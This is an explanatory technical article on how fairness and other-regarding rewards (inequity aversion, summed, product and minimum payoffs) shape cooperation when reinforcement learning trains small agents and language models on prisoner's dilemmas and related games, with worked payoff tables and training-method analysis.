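In 1999, the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that many people dislike unequal outcomes as such. Their model was meant to explain laboratory results that pure self-interest could not. In the dictator game, for example, one person decides how much of a sum of money to give to a stranger, and most give between 10% and 50%. For two players, their formula is

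$$r = u_{\text{own}} - \alpha \max(u_{\text{partner}} - u_{\text{own}},\, 0) - \beta \max(u_{\text{own}} - u_{\text{partner}},\, 0)$$

The α term penalises being behind and is often described as envy. The β term penalises being ahead and is often described as guilt. The 4, 3, 1, 0 game becomes:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | −4α |
| **Defect** | 4 − 4β | 1 |

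Once β exceeds 1/4, an agent gets a higher reward from cooperating with a cooperator than from exploiting it. The general threshold is (T − R)/(T − S), which is 2/5 for the 5, 3, 1, 0 game. But no positive value of α or β makes it worthwhile to cooperate with a defector, because the agent earns nothing and also ends up with less than the other player. The result is a coordination game like the stag hunt, in which each player has to trust the other to cooperate.

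Envy makes that trust harder to justify. With β at 0.5 and no envy, an agent should cooperate if it expects its partner to cooperate more than half the time. If α is also 0.5, the expected rate has to be above three quarters. Fehr and Schmidt argued that people usually mind being behind more than being ahead. If so, a reward copied from human preferences would make cooperation fragile in this game.

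Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave such preferences to small learners in five-player games. Their strongest results came with α at 5 and β at 0.05. In the table above, defection remains dominant with those values, since exploiting a cooperator still yields 3.8. The preferences worked in the paper partly because agents could fine one another. In Harvest, where apples stop growing back if the group picks too many, a single agent with a strong aversion to being behind fined the overconsumers and kept the apples growing, though the fines destroyed much of the group's gain. The prisoner's dilemma has no fines, so the only way to punish a partner is to defect.

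### One round or the running total?

Another part of the explanation is that Hughes and colleagues did not compare payoffs one step at a time. In their games, one player may eat an apple now and another ten steps later, so a step-by-step comparison would find inequality nearly everywhere. They compare a running sum instead:

$$e_t = \gamma\lambda \, e_{t-1} + u_t$$

Here u is the payoff at the current step, γ is the discount factor, and λ is a second parameter that sets how quickly old payoffs lose weight. In a matrix game, both players receive their payoffs at the same time, so a designer can compare those payoffs either round by round or as totals.

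A running total increases the effect of a small penalty. If a player defects once against a cooperator in the 4, 3, 1, 0 game and γλ is 0.9, the gap is 4 points in that round, 3.6 in the next, 3.24 in the one after, and so on, adding up to 40. Even with β at 0.05, the penalties total 2 points over a long game if later rewards count in full, while the defection gains only 1.

The total also makes the best move depend on who is ahead. The table below gives an agent's reward for the current round of the 4, 3, 1, 0 game, with α and β both at 0.5 and no fading:

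| Standing before the round | Both cooperate | Agent cooperates, partner defects | Agent defects, partner cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 3 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent 4 points ahead | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Agent 4 points behind | 1 | −4 | 4 | −1 |

When the totals are level, this is the earlier coordination game. An agent that is ahead does best by cooperating whatever its partner does, and one that is behind does best by defecting. If both players have this reward and one exploits the other, their best moves in the next round reverse the exploitation and bring the totals level. This resembles reciprocity, although the reward has no term for the partner's past moves. It works only if the agents can tell who is ahead, and Hughes and colleagues let theirs observe everyone's running sum.

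Designers also choose when the count starts again. Hughes and colleagues reset it at the start of every game. Mohamed and colleagues add a ledger that carries over from one game to the next, so that an agent which has been ahead for several games gains less from staying there. They tested it in Escape Room, where some agents must pull a costly lever before the others can leave. With the ledger, the agents shared the job of pulling the lever, which had previously fallen to the same ones every time. (Their agents also estimate the others' payoffs instead of being told them.)

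Mohamed and colleagues point out that a running total counts only what an agent has already earned. An agent that has just cleaned the river looks badly off, even though it may be about to eat the apples that grow as a result. They therefore tried adding a forecast of future earnings to the total.

### The worse-off player's payoff and the product

A reward can also count only the lower of the two payoffs, an idea often linked to the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how the worst-off fare. Another option is to multiply the two payoffs, which gives what economists call Nash welfare. Maximising this product is the same as maximising the sum of the payoffs' logarithms, which telecommunications engineers call proportional fairness and use to divide network capacity.

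The next table compares these rewards with the earlier ones in the 4, 3, 1, 0 game. The last column shows how often an agent must expect its partner to cooperate before cooperating becomes the better choice in a single round.

| Reward | Both cooperate | Agent cooperates, partner defects | Agent defects, partner cooperates | Both defect | Cooperate if partner's rate is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
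| Own payoff | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | never |
| Sum | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | any rate |
| Inequity aversion (α = β = 0.5) | 3 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Worse-off player's payoff | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Product | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/10 |

Inequity aversion, the worse-off player's payoff and the product of the payoffs all give a coordination game, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. They differ in how likely the partner must be to cooperate before cooperating is worthwhile. Under the product, a one-in-nine chance is enough. Only the sum of the payoffs removes mutual defection as an equilibrium.

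Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, use a formula that contains the sum, the product and the minimum as special cases. Economists introduced it in 1961 to describe how far capital can replace labour in production:

$$r = \left( w \, u_{\text{own}}^{\rho} + (1-w)\, u_{\text{partner}}^{\rho} \right)^{1/\rho}$$

The number w is the weight on the agent's own payoff, and ρ controls the concern for equality. When ρ is 1, the formula is a weighted sum. As ρ approaches 0 it becomes a weighted product, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity it becomes the smaller payoff. (Wei and colleagues write that an agent with ρ at 0 ignores inequality, but in their formula that is true at 1.)

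With equal weights, mutual cooperation in the 4, 3, 1, 0 game is worth 3 and mutual defection 1 for any ρ. A round in which only one player defects is worth 2 when ρ is 1, exactly 1 when ρ is one half, and 0.125 when ρ is 0.2. Cooperation is therefore dominant when ρ is above one half, and mutual defection is an equilibrium again when ρ is below it. A reward that penalises unequal outcomes more heavily gives an agent less reason to cooperate when the other player defects.

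Whether the designer applies these rewards to single rounds or to totals can matter even more than it does for inequity aversion. In a round of Piche and colleagues' Trust-and-Split, the pair earns most when the player who values the coins more takes all ten, but the product of their payoffs is then zero. The product is highest when each player takes five coins, which is also the division that mutual greed produces. The worse-off player's payoff is highest when the player who values the coins more gets only about one. Over many rounds, however, each player has the higher valuation about half the time. If the designer applies either reward to the players' totals, the best policy is to let the player who values the coins more take all ten in each round. Each player then averages 50 points per round, compared with 27.5 if they always take five coins each.

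### Where the summed reward falls short

In the standard prisoner's dilemma, the sum of the players' payoffs looks like the best reward because it makes cooperation dominant and has no parameters to set, but it has weaknesses in other games.

Rewarding each player with the sum of both payoffs works well in the stag hunt used by Tennant and colleagues. The players earn 3 points in total if only one hunts the stag and 2 if neither does, so hunting the stag becomes dominant. But in Madhushani and colleagues' version, a hare hunter always earns 2, a lone stag hunter earns nothing, and players who hunt the stag together earn 4 each. The sums are then 8 if both hunt the stag, 2 if only one does, and 4 if neither does. Hunting the stag alone lowers the total, so mutual hare hunting remains an equilibrium. No finite social weight can change this, because a partner who hunts hare earns 2 whatever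 the other player does.

Rewarding players with the sum of both payoffs makes it easier to reach the good equilibrium, where both hunt the stag. Under the own-payoff reward, a player in this game should hunt the stag if the partner is more than 50% likely to join. Under the sum, the threshold falls to 25%. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that in two-player stag hunts, raising either player's social weight enlarges the range of starting beliefs from which both end up hunting the stag. Giving just one player a high enough weight makes this happen from any starting beliefs short of certainty, but if hunting the hare gives the same payoff whatever the partner does, that player has to disregard its own payoff entirely.

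The experiments with small learners gave similar results. With two players, giving one of them the equal-weight reward helped almost as much as giving it to both, though neither guaranteed the good outcome. With five players, the effect depended on the set-up. In a game where everyone chooses a level of effort and the lowest level determines what the project is worth to all of them, even several other-regarding players sometimes made no difference. In both the proof and the experiments, players cannot respond to the history of play, whereas a language model with a record of earlier rounds can.

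A different difficulty arises when T + S is greater than 2R, as in the chicken game with payoffs of 4, 2, 1 and 0. The summed reward then favours having exactly one player defect in each round, but it doesn't matter to the sum which one. Over two rounds, the totals compare as follows:

| Pattern over two rounds | Totals | Sum | Product | Worse-off player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both swerve twice | 4 and 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 |
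| They take turns | 5 and 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 |
| The same player swerves twice | 2 and 8 | 10 | 16 | 2 |

Permanent exploitation and taking turns score equally well when the reward is the sum of the players' payoffs. Taking turns scores higher when the reward is the product of the players' total payoffs across rounds, or the worse-off player's total.

The sum also depends on the units in which each player's points are recorded. Dividing the column player's points in the 4, 3, 1, 0 game by ten doesn't change what a selfish column player would do, but the sum for mutual cooperation becomes 3.3, while the sum when the row player exploits the column player is 4. Training on the sum would therefore teach the row player to defect and the column player to cooperate. The product avoids this problem because dividing one player's points by ten divides every product by ten and leaves their order unchanged.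 The units are the same by construction in a symmetrical prisoner's dilemma, but in games where players value things differently, the designer has to decide what counts as equal. Piche and colleagues made the whole collection in Split No-Comm worth the same to both players.

The product has a weakness: adding the same number to every payoff can change the game's equilibria, although multiplying every payoff by the same positive number cannot. This matters because a payoff of 0 makes the product 0 and its logarithm undefined, so *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* assumes that all payoffs are positive. Adding 1 to every payoff meets that assumption by turning 4, 3, 1, 0 into 5, 4, 2, 1. But one-sided defection then has a product of 5 and mutual defection a product of 4, so cooperation becomes dominant and mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. Adding any amount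 above half a point has the same effect.

### What fairness rewards did in small learners

*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* combines the logarithms with a social weight, so that the reward is log u_own + a log u_partner. Its main theorem on matrix games gives the weight at which mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium:

$$a = \frac{\log T - \log R}{\log R - \log S}$$

This is the earlier threshold against a cooperator, with payoffs replaced by their logarithms. For the shifted payoffs 5, 4, 2, 1, it is only 0.16. The theorem doesn't cover replies to a defector, for which the same calculation gives 0.76. Between 0.16 and 0.76, mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so learners could still end up there.

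For longer games, the method takes the logarithm of each agent's expected total payoff instead of single payoffs. During learning, this in effect divides each player's gains by what that player already expects to earn. An extra apple for a player who expects ten therefore counts ten times as much as one for a player who expects a hundred.

They tested this in Cleanup with seven agents, each with its own small network. When all agents shared one objective, those trained on the fairness reward collected about 120 apples per game by the end of training, and those trained on the plain sum collected about 40. With the plain sum, only two of the seven agents harvested, while the others cleaned or did nothing. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for equal shares to 1 for extreme inequality, was close to 0.8. Agents trained on the fairness reward did best at a social weight of 0.7. Of the weights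 tried with the main algorithm, a weight of 1 gave the fewest apples and the least equality.

The size of this advantage is uncertain. Training lasted only 300,000 steps, so the agents trained on the sum may just have been slower to learn. The researchers have not proved that their algorithm settles on any equilibrium, and they note that seven agents put little pressure on the supply of apples.

Wei and colleagues also used Cleanup, with two agents and far longer training. They applied their formula to each agent's future returns, so the comparison looks ahead where that of Hughes and colleagues looks back. In the harder version of the game, where the cleaning tool fails half the time, they ran each reward ten times:

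| Reward | Runs in which both agents cleaned | Collective reward per step | Equality (1 = equal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 0 of 10 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Sum | 0 of 10 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Combined altruism and fairness | 9 of 10 | 0.31 | 0.77 |

Compared with the own-payoff reward, the sum reward raised the total by half but made the outcome much less equal. One agent did all the cleaning while the other ate nearly all the apples. Inequity aversion led to more equal shares but little extra cleaning. The combined reward did better on both counts, and varying its two parameters suggested why. More weight on the partner led to more cleaning, and a lower ρ spread the work and the apples more evenly without much changing the amount of cleaning. When the agents gave almost no weight to their own payoffs, the outcome again became much less equal.

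The combined reward also beat the sum in Harvest, with a collective reward of 0.72 against 0.58, but all the rewards led to fairly equal outcomes among players in that game, and fairness contributed little. Part of the gap may come from tuning, since Wei and colleagues searched for good values of w and ρ in each game beforehand and the sum has no parameters to tune.

Two independent groups have found that small learners trained on the sum of all players' rewards settle into unequal roles in Cleanup. It is less clear that this would happen in a matrix game. Cleanup rewards a division of labour, and one agent can do all the cleaning while the total stays fairly high. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1, 0 or 5, 3, 1, 0, the sum is highest when both players cooperate, so training on it does not favour an unequal outcome. The findings are more relevant to chicken and to games about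 dividing goods.

### A weight that depends on the partner's conduct

All the rewards so far apply the same formula whether a partner cooperates or defects. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, vary the weight with the partner's behavior. Their agents give part of their reward to others, which leaves the total unchanged. The share an agent gives a partner depends on how much better the partner's move was for the agent than the move the agent expected. A partner whose move was worse than expected gets nothing.

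In a prisoner's dilemma, this has a simple form. Suppose each player expects the other to cooperate with probability q and judges moves by the current round's payoffs alone. It then gives a cooperating partner a share of 1 − q and a defecting partner nothing. With 4, 3, 1, 0, the row player's table becomes:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 4(1 − q) |
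| **Defect** | 4q | 1 |

Cooperation is dominant when q is below 3/4, and defection is dominant above that. Once players expect cooperation, they stop rewarding it, and the incentive to defect returns. Kong and colleagues' calculations, which cover a wide range of payoffs, fit this pattern. Their agents learned to cooperate fully in stag hunts, but in prisoner's dilemmas and games like chicken they settled into cooperating more than half the time.

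## How is an other-regarding reward turned into a training signal?

Best-response calculations show which action a reward favours, but a model learns only from the games it plays. In each training step, the model plays a batch of games, and the software computes an advantage for each move by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, from the move's reward. The tokens representing the move become more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Only the reward formula needs to change in this step to switch from an own-payoff reward to an other-regarding one.

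### Four games, two rewards

Suppose a model plays four single rounds with the 4, 3, 1, 0 table, and each possible outcome occurs once. With the batch average as the baseline, the advantages are:

| Model's move, partner's move | Own payoff | Advantage | Sum of payoffs | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 3 | +1 | 6 | +2 |
| C, D | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| D, C | 4 | +2 | 4 | 0 |
| D, D | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |

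Under the own-payoff reward, cooperating has an average advantage of −0.5 and defecting has +0.5, so the update makes defection more likely. Under the summed reward, the averages are +1 and −1, so the update makes cooperation more likely. For a social weight of a, the average advantage of cooperating is (3a − 1)/2, which is positive when a is above 1/3. Cooperation is also dominant above that weight.

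In a small batch, own-payoff training can favour the action that earns less on average. If the model had played only the first and last of these games, it would have earned 3 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so training would have favoured cooperation. The model's payoff is noisy because the partner's move changes it by 3 points, while the model's own move changes it by only 1. The sum of the two payoffs is less noisy, because each player's move changes it by 2. If the partner cooperates half the time at random, own-payoff training needs about nine times as many games as training on the sum to identify, with the same confidence, which action has the higher expected reward.

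### PPO and its two penalties

Tennant and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Each of their 1,000 training episodes began with a random history, followed by five rounds against tit-for-tat or three against another learning model, and ended with one update to the model. An extra output of the network, called the critic, learns to predict the reward from the prompt, and PPO uses this prediction as its baseline. Against tit-for-tat, a good critic can remove the noise from the partner's moves, because the history in the prompt determines the partner's next move. PPO also discourages large changes to an answer's probability in a single update, usually those beyond about 20%.

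A model trained only to score points may lose other abilities, such as writing coherent text. PPO for language models therefore usually includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, named the KL penalty after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The software subtracts this amount from the reward:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

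The numerator is the probability of the answer under the current model, the denominator is its probability under the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

The KL penalty can blunt a weak social weight. In a single round, a model that fully maximised the penalised reward would multiply its original odds of cooperating by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where Δ is the extra reward for cooperating. With a social weight of 0.4 in the 4, 3, 1, 0 game, Δ is 0.2. If β is also 0.2, the odds rise by a factor of 2.7, so a model that originally cooperated 10% of the time would end up at 23%, even though cooperation is now dominant. Under the summed reward Δ is 2 and the factor is about 22,000, which overwhelms the penalty. (Tennant and colleagues tried 0.1 and 0.2 as starting values for β, but they also rescaled the rewards and let β adjust during training, so these figures are only illustrative.)

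The second penalty is the −6 for illegal answers, which Tennant and colleagues chose after also trying −15 and −100. Adding a fifth game with an illegal answer to the batch above lowers the own-payoff baseline from 2 to 0.4. The average advantage becomes +1.1 for cooperating and +2.1 for defecting, so the update favours both legal answers, but defection more. A model that often breaks the format therefore learns the format and the strategy at the same time.

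Tennant and colleagues let the model generate any token, rather than only the legal ones, because a model trained with restricted outputs might hide undesirable behaviour. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, made the same choice when they trained pairs of Gemma models with PPO. They used single letters as labels, penalised any other reply and left rounds with such replies out of both players' histories.

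### GRPO for whole games

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a critic. Its usual form samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. This takes too much compute in a repeated game, because each round's prompt contains the earlier rounds, so every history that arose would need its own group of answers.

Piche and colleagues compare complete games instead. They prepare several set-ups, each with its own random seed, a number that fixes chance events such as the values of the items. The models play K games from each seed. The advantage of a move in round t of game k is

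$$A_t^{(k)} = G_t^{(k)} - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{m \neq k} G_t^{(m)}$$

where G is the player's discounted sum of rewards from round t onwards. The baseline is thus the average for the same player and round in the other games with that seed. Every token that the model wrote in a round receives that round's advantage.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that leaving each game out of its own baseline only changes the scale of the advantages. In the four-game batch, it multiplies every advantage by 4/3, so cooperating has an average advantage of −0.67 instead of −0.5 under the own-payoff reward.

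Sharing a seed matters most when luck strongly affects the score. In Trust-and-Split, a player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points instead of 1, so without the shared seed a greedy claim might seem successful just because the player held a good hand. When Piche and colleagues removed the grouping from their Advantage Alignment training, the average score in Trust-and-Split fell from 41.3 to 27.0. The prisoner's dilemma has no chance events, so all its games count as sharing a seed.

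Games that share a seed can still have different histories. Suppose that by the sixth round both players are cooperating in one game and defecting in the others. The cooperative game will probably earn more after that, so most later moves in it get positive advantages. Even a defection in that game could get a positive advantage, and correcting this error takes a large number of games.

For the summed-reward variant, Piche and colleagues replace each player's reward with

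$$r(s,\mathbf{a}) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} r^j(s,\mathbf{a})$$

Here s is the state of the game, **a** the players' moves and n the number of players. In Trust-and-Split, this variant produced near-perfect cooperators that greedy partners could exploit. It gives both players the same reward, so their moves in the same round also get the same advantage. If one cooperates and the other defects in a batch dominated by mutual defection, their total is above average and the update reinforces both moves. The cooperator's move raised the total, but this becomes clear only by comparing games, because defection also appears in all the low-scoring ones.

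### Reward or update coefficient?

A designer can also leave the reward unchanged and add the social term to the coefficient, the number that multiplies each move's gradient in the update. In ordinary training, this coefficient is the agent's own advantage. In the four-game batch, the partner's payoffs are 3, 4, 0 and 1, which give advantages of +1, +2, −2 and −1. Adding these to the model's own advantages gives +2, 0, 0 and −2, the same as for the summed reward. The two methods agree for any fixed social weight, as long as the software computes advantages only by subtracting averages.

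Wherever the designer puts it, a term that doesn't depend on the agent's own action has no effect on the expected update. If b is such a term, its contribution is

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, b\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) = b\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all answers add up to 1, so they cannot all rise by the same amount. This is also why subtracting a baseline is safe.

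Suppose a designer adds 10 points to the model's reward whenever its partner cooperates. The own-payoff rewards in the batch become 13, 0, 14 and 1, but the average advantages are still −0.5 for cooperating and +0.5 for defecting, because the players move at the same time and the model can't influence its partner's choice in that round. The bonus could matter in a repeated game if the partner reciprocates and the software credits each move with later rewards. But the partner's payoff works as a social term even in a single round, because the model's cooperation raises it by 3 points.

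When the social term is more than a fixed weight on the partner's payoff, it matters whether the designer puts it in the reward or in the coefficient. Mohamed and colleagues compared the two in small learners trained with PPO. Putting the term in the reward also changes what the critic learns to predict, whereas putting it in the coefficient leaves both the reward and the critic unchanged. Inequity aversion worked only in the reward, where an agent that gets ahead loses part of its return and can learn to avoid getting ahead. In the coefficient, being ahead only shifts some of the weight from the agent's own score to the others', and nothing discourages the agent from staying ahead. Agents trained this way never learned to open the door in Escape Room.

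A simple concern for others' outcomes did better when it was placed in the coefficient in two of the three games, and about equally well in the third. But the update averages over all the other agents, so an agent's effect on any one of them counted for less as the group grew. Neither result is evidence about language models.

Piche and colleagues' Advantage Alignment also changes the coefficient. For a player facing one partner, the coefficient in round t is

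$$A_t^{\text{own}} + \beta\gamma\, A_t^{\text{partner}} \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A_k^{\text{own}}$$

where β is now the strength of the added term. The partner's advantage has a positive weight if the player's recent moves have gone well and a negative one if they have gone badly. Training therefore favours moves that help a partner after good rounds and hurt it after bad ones, and in most runs the models learned to reciprocate.

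### What rescaling does

Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this division changes the direction of the expected gradient, while subtracting a baseline preserves the gradient. The division also cancels any positive factor that multiplies all the rewards, so training on the sum of two payoffs is identical to training on their average.

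Rescaling can remove the effect of the social weight's size. In the 4, 3, 1, 0 game, cooperating against a partner whose move is fixed changes the reward by 3a − 1, which is positive when the social weight a is above 1/3 and negative when it is below. In a group of single rounds split evenly between the two actions, dividing by the standard deviation turns the advantages into +1 and −1 for any a other than 1/3. A social weight of 0.4 then pushes towards cooperation as hard as a weight of 1, and a weight of 0.3 pushes towards defection as hard as a weight of 0.

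In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe the same loss of information in training with several rewards. For example, in a group of two answers, total rewards of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as total rewards of 0 and 2. They propose rescaling each reward separately before adding them. If a designer treats the two players' payoffs as separate rewards, the result no longer depends on the units of each player's points, as a plain sum does.

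But separate rescaling also removes information that an other-regarding reward needs. Against a partner that always cooperates, cooperating lowers the model's payoff by 1 point and raises the partner's by 3. Rescaling makes the loss and the gain equally large, so with equal weights they cancel and the model receives no signal. Liu and colleagues tested their method on tool use, mathematics and coding, where the rewards measure different qualities of an answer. In a matrix game, both payoffs are in the same unit, and the reason to cooperate is that the partner gains more than the model loses.

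Dividing by the standard deviation also causes problems when rewards include outliers or are nearly tied. In the four-game batch, the own-payoff gap between defecting and cooperating is 0.63 standard deviations. Adding one illegal answer with a reward of −6 reduces it to 0.29. If nearly every game ends in mutual cooperation, the standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it magnifies any remaining differences. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in such updates grows in inverse proportion to the variance of the rewards.

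*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) recommends dropping the division. Piche and colleagues also drop it, and instead divide all rewards by a fixed constant, 5 in the prisoner's dilemma and 100 in the division games. Dropping the division is safer for comparing social weights, but it may not always train better. In Liu and colleagues' tool-use experiment, GRPO without the division learned to give correct answers about as well as standard GRPO but failed to learn the required format.

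### Later rounds and a changing partner

Most reinforcement learning for language models treats each reply as a complete episode with its own immediate reward. A model trained this way on a repeated game is never rewarded for how its move affects what the partner does next. Garcia Segura and colleagues report that the default PPO in TRL, a widely used training library, works this way, so they wrote their own version for twenty-round games.

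Tennant and colleagues used TRL with mostly default settings and don't mention rewards from later rounds, so their model probably received credit only for the current round. This would explain why it learned to defect when trained on its own payoff against tit-for-tat, although cooperating earns more over several rounds. Piche and colleagues' models, which received credit for later rounds, learned to cooperate with a reciprocating partner.

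The summed reward is less sensitive to this choice, because in the 4, 3, 1, 0 game even training that ignores future rounds favours cooperation. Giving the whole game one score isn't a good substitute for assigning credit to each round. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a study of conversational caregiving agents, points out that a single score for a conversation can't show which turns contributed to it.

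Training is also harder when the partner is learning, because the best action may change. Under the summed reward, cooperating in the 4, 3, 1, 0 game always adds 2 points, whatever the partner does. Under inequity aversion with α and β at 0.5, cooperating earns more reward than defecting only if the partner cooperates more than three quarters of the time. In the four-game batch, where the partner cooperates half the time, this reward gives cooperating an average advantage of −0.5, the same as the own-payoff reward. Two copies that start out cooperating half the time would move towards defection, while copies that start at 90% would move towards full cooperation.

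One remedy is to freeze the partner for a while, which gives the model a stable problem to learn but means its experience is always slightly out of date. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) applied GRPO to a competitive fifty-round game between a seeker and a hider. In one run, the researchers collected twenty matches per role against a frozen copy of the model, then made 300 updates without collecting new ones. The model's results rose and fell between checkpoints instead of improving steadily. They later alternated between collecting new matches and making 75 updates, each time using the previous version as the frozen partner.

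When one model plays both sides, each side may also need its own baseline. *SPIRAL* (2025), which trains language models on zero-sum games, estimates advantages separately for each role to reduce noise. Separate baselines matter less in a prisoner's dilemma, where the two positions are identical. In Bach-or-Stravinsky, if the reward were each player's own payoff and both players shared a baseline, the row player's 3 points would look good and the column player's 2 would look poor, even though they chose the same concert. The summed reward removes this difference because both players receive 5.

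Training can also degrade the model's language. Piche and colleagues' software generates games with a slightly older copy of the model than the one being updated, and it limits the correction for this difference to a factor of two. In the Advantage Alignment runs that failed, the probabilities computed during generation and during training eventually diverged. The models' language drifted and they often broke the answer format, and the retries slowed training. The researchers used no KL penalty in the prisoner's dilemma and a very small one in the other games, but they did not test whether a larger one would have helped.

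### When the prompt asks for something else

Tennant and colleagues prompt the model during training to get the highest possible score, whichever reward they use. When the reward is the sum of the players' payoffs, the prompt conflicts with it if the model takes "score" to mean its own points.

Training makes whichever answer earned more reward more likely after that prompt, so the model can still learn the answer the reward favours. But the reward doesn't determine why the model gives that answer. The model might come to treat "score" as the joint total, ignore the question, or prefer one label. All of these earn the same reward during training, but they would lead to different behaviour if a user changed the question or the labels.

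The mismatch may also make training harder. If the original model tends to defect because the prompt seems to be about its own points, the KL penalty pulls the model being trained back towards defection. With a prompt about maximising the combined total, the model might start closer to the behaviour that earns the most reward. Tennant and colleagues did not train a model on such a prompt, so we can't tell from their results how much the wording mattered.

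One test prompt gave the trained models the partner's last move but no payoffs and no goal. Models trained on the sum of the players' payoffs answered a cooperative move with cooperation more often than chance, so at least part of what they had learned did not depend on being asked for a high score. But it may not have been concern for the partner. The test labels, action3 and action4, were in the same numerical order as the training labels, so the models may have learned only to choose the lower number.

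## What do language models learn from these rewards?

Tennant and colleagues trained Gemma2-2b-it separately on four rewards, and it learned to play differently under each. It defected when the reward was its own payoff. When the reward was the sum of both payoffs, it cooperated whatever its partner had done. When the reward was a penalty for betraying cooperators, it cooperated with partners who had just cooperated and mostly defected against those who had not. When the reward combined this penalty with its own payoff, it learned something close to tit-for-tat. This is the most detailed evidence on how other-regarding rewards change a language model, but the model, released in 2024, is tiny by today's standards, and the prompts show only one previous round.

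### Four rewards for one game

Two of the rewards come from moral philosophy. The utilitarian reward is the same as the summed reward, because utilitarians judge an act by how much it adds to everyone's welfare. The deontological reward is based on whether an act obeys a rule, which here is not to defect against a partner who cooperated in the previous round. The model gets −3 for breaking the rule and 0 for any other valid answer. The researchers compared these two rewards with the own-payoff reward and with a combined reward, which is the model's own payoff minus 3 points whenever it breaks the rule.

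In the 4, 3, 1, 0 game, how much each reward favours cooperation in the current round depends, at most, on what the partner did in the round before:

| Reward | Gain from cooperating after the partner cooperated | Gain from cooperating after the partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | −1 | −1 |
| Sum of payoffs | +2 | +2 |
| Deontological | +3 | 0 |
| Combined | +2 | −1 |

The model's own previous move doesn't affect any of these numbers, so the four possible previous rounds reduce to two cases. The table leaves out effects on later rounds, and the training probably did too.

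Only the combined reward favours different actions in the two cases. A model that maximises it round by round cooperates after cooperation and defects after defection, which is tit-for-tat. The model's own payoff always favours defection, and the penalty alone gives no reason to defect against a defector. Once the penalty outweighs the gain from defecting, increasing it further doesn't change which action the reward favours. The penalty must exceed 1 point in this game, and 2 points in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game against a partner who cooperates again.

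### What the model learned against tit-for-tat

In the main experiment, Tennant and colleagues trained five models on each reward against a tit-for-tat program, using a different random seed for each model. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, here about 5% of the number in the full model. Each trained model then played ten games of five rounds against a partner that moved at random, which ensured that it met both cooperation and defection regardless of its own moves.

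They report the results mainly as charts grouped by the partner's last move, and describe the patterns in words:

| Reward | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Defected | Defected |
| Sum of payoffs | Cooperated | Cooperated |
| Deontological | Almost always cooperated | Mostly defected |
| Combined | Avoided defecting | Made nearly all its defections here |

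The own-payoff and combined rows describe play at the end of training, and the other two describe the test against the random partner.

The models trained on their own payoff ended up defecting nearly 100% of the time. When the labels were swapped throughout training, so that action2 meant cooperation, the models cooperated slightly more early on but ended up defecting just as often. The researchers call constant defection a Nash equilibrium against tit-for-tat, but this is true only of a single round. Over several rounds, cooperating with tit-for-tat earns more.

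With the summed reward, the model learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat, though more slowly than with the deontological reward. In the test it cooperated nearly always, even after the random partner had defected. Tennant and colleagues offer two possible reasons: cooperation was the best choice throughout training, or the model could not take its partner's previous move into account. The first seems sufficient, since defection never earns a higher summed reward in this game. The second is hard to reconcile with the deontological results, because there the same model, given the same prompts, learned to respond to the previous move.

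Under the deontological reward, the model quickly learned to stop betraying cooperators. During training it also became more likely to cooperate in general, although the reward is 0 for either action after a defection. One likely reason is that the prompts for the two cases are nearly identical, so an update that makes action1 more likely in one case probably makes it more likely in the other. Another is that tit-for-tat cooperates after the model cooperates, so a cooperative model rarely sees a defection. That would also explain why these models looked cooperative in training but mostly defected after the random partner's defections. Since the reward is the same for either response to a defector, their response is an incidental result of the original model and the training run.

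The models trained on the combined reward cooperated in about half of all rounds while avoiding betrayal. This is what tit-for-tat would do here. What follows when tit-for-tat meets tit-for-tat depends on the random previous round that opened each training episode:

| Previous round at the start | What follows | Model's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Steady cooperation | 3 |
| Both defected | Steady defection | 1 |
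| Only one cooperated | The players take turns defecting | about 2 |

If all four starting rounds are equally likely, the model cooperates half the time and averages about 2 points. The combined reward appears to have taught the model to reciprocate, but not to recover from a bad start. Crediting moves with later rewards could change this, because cooperating once brings tit-for-tat back to cooperating, which would be worth the point the model gives up if the discount factor is above 1/3.

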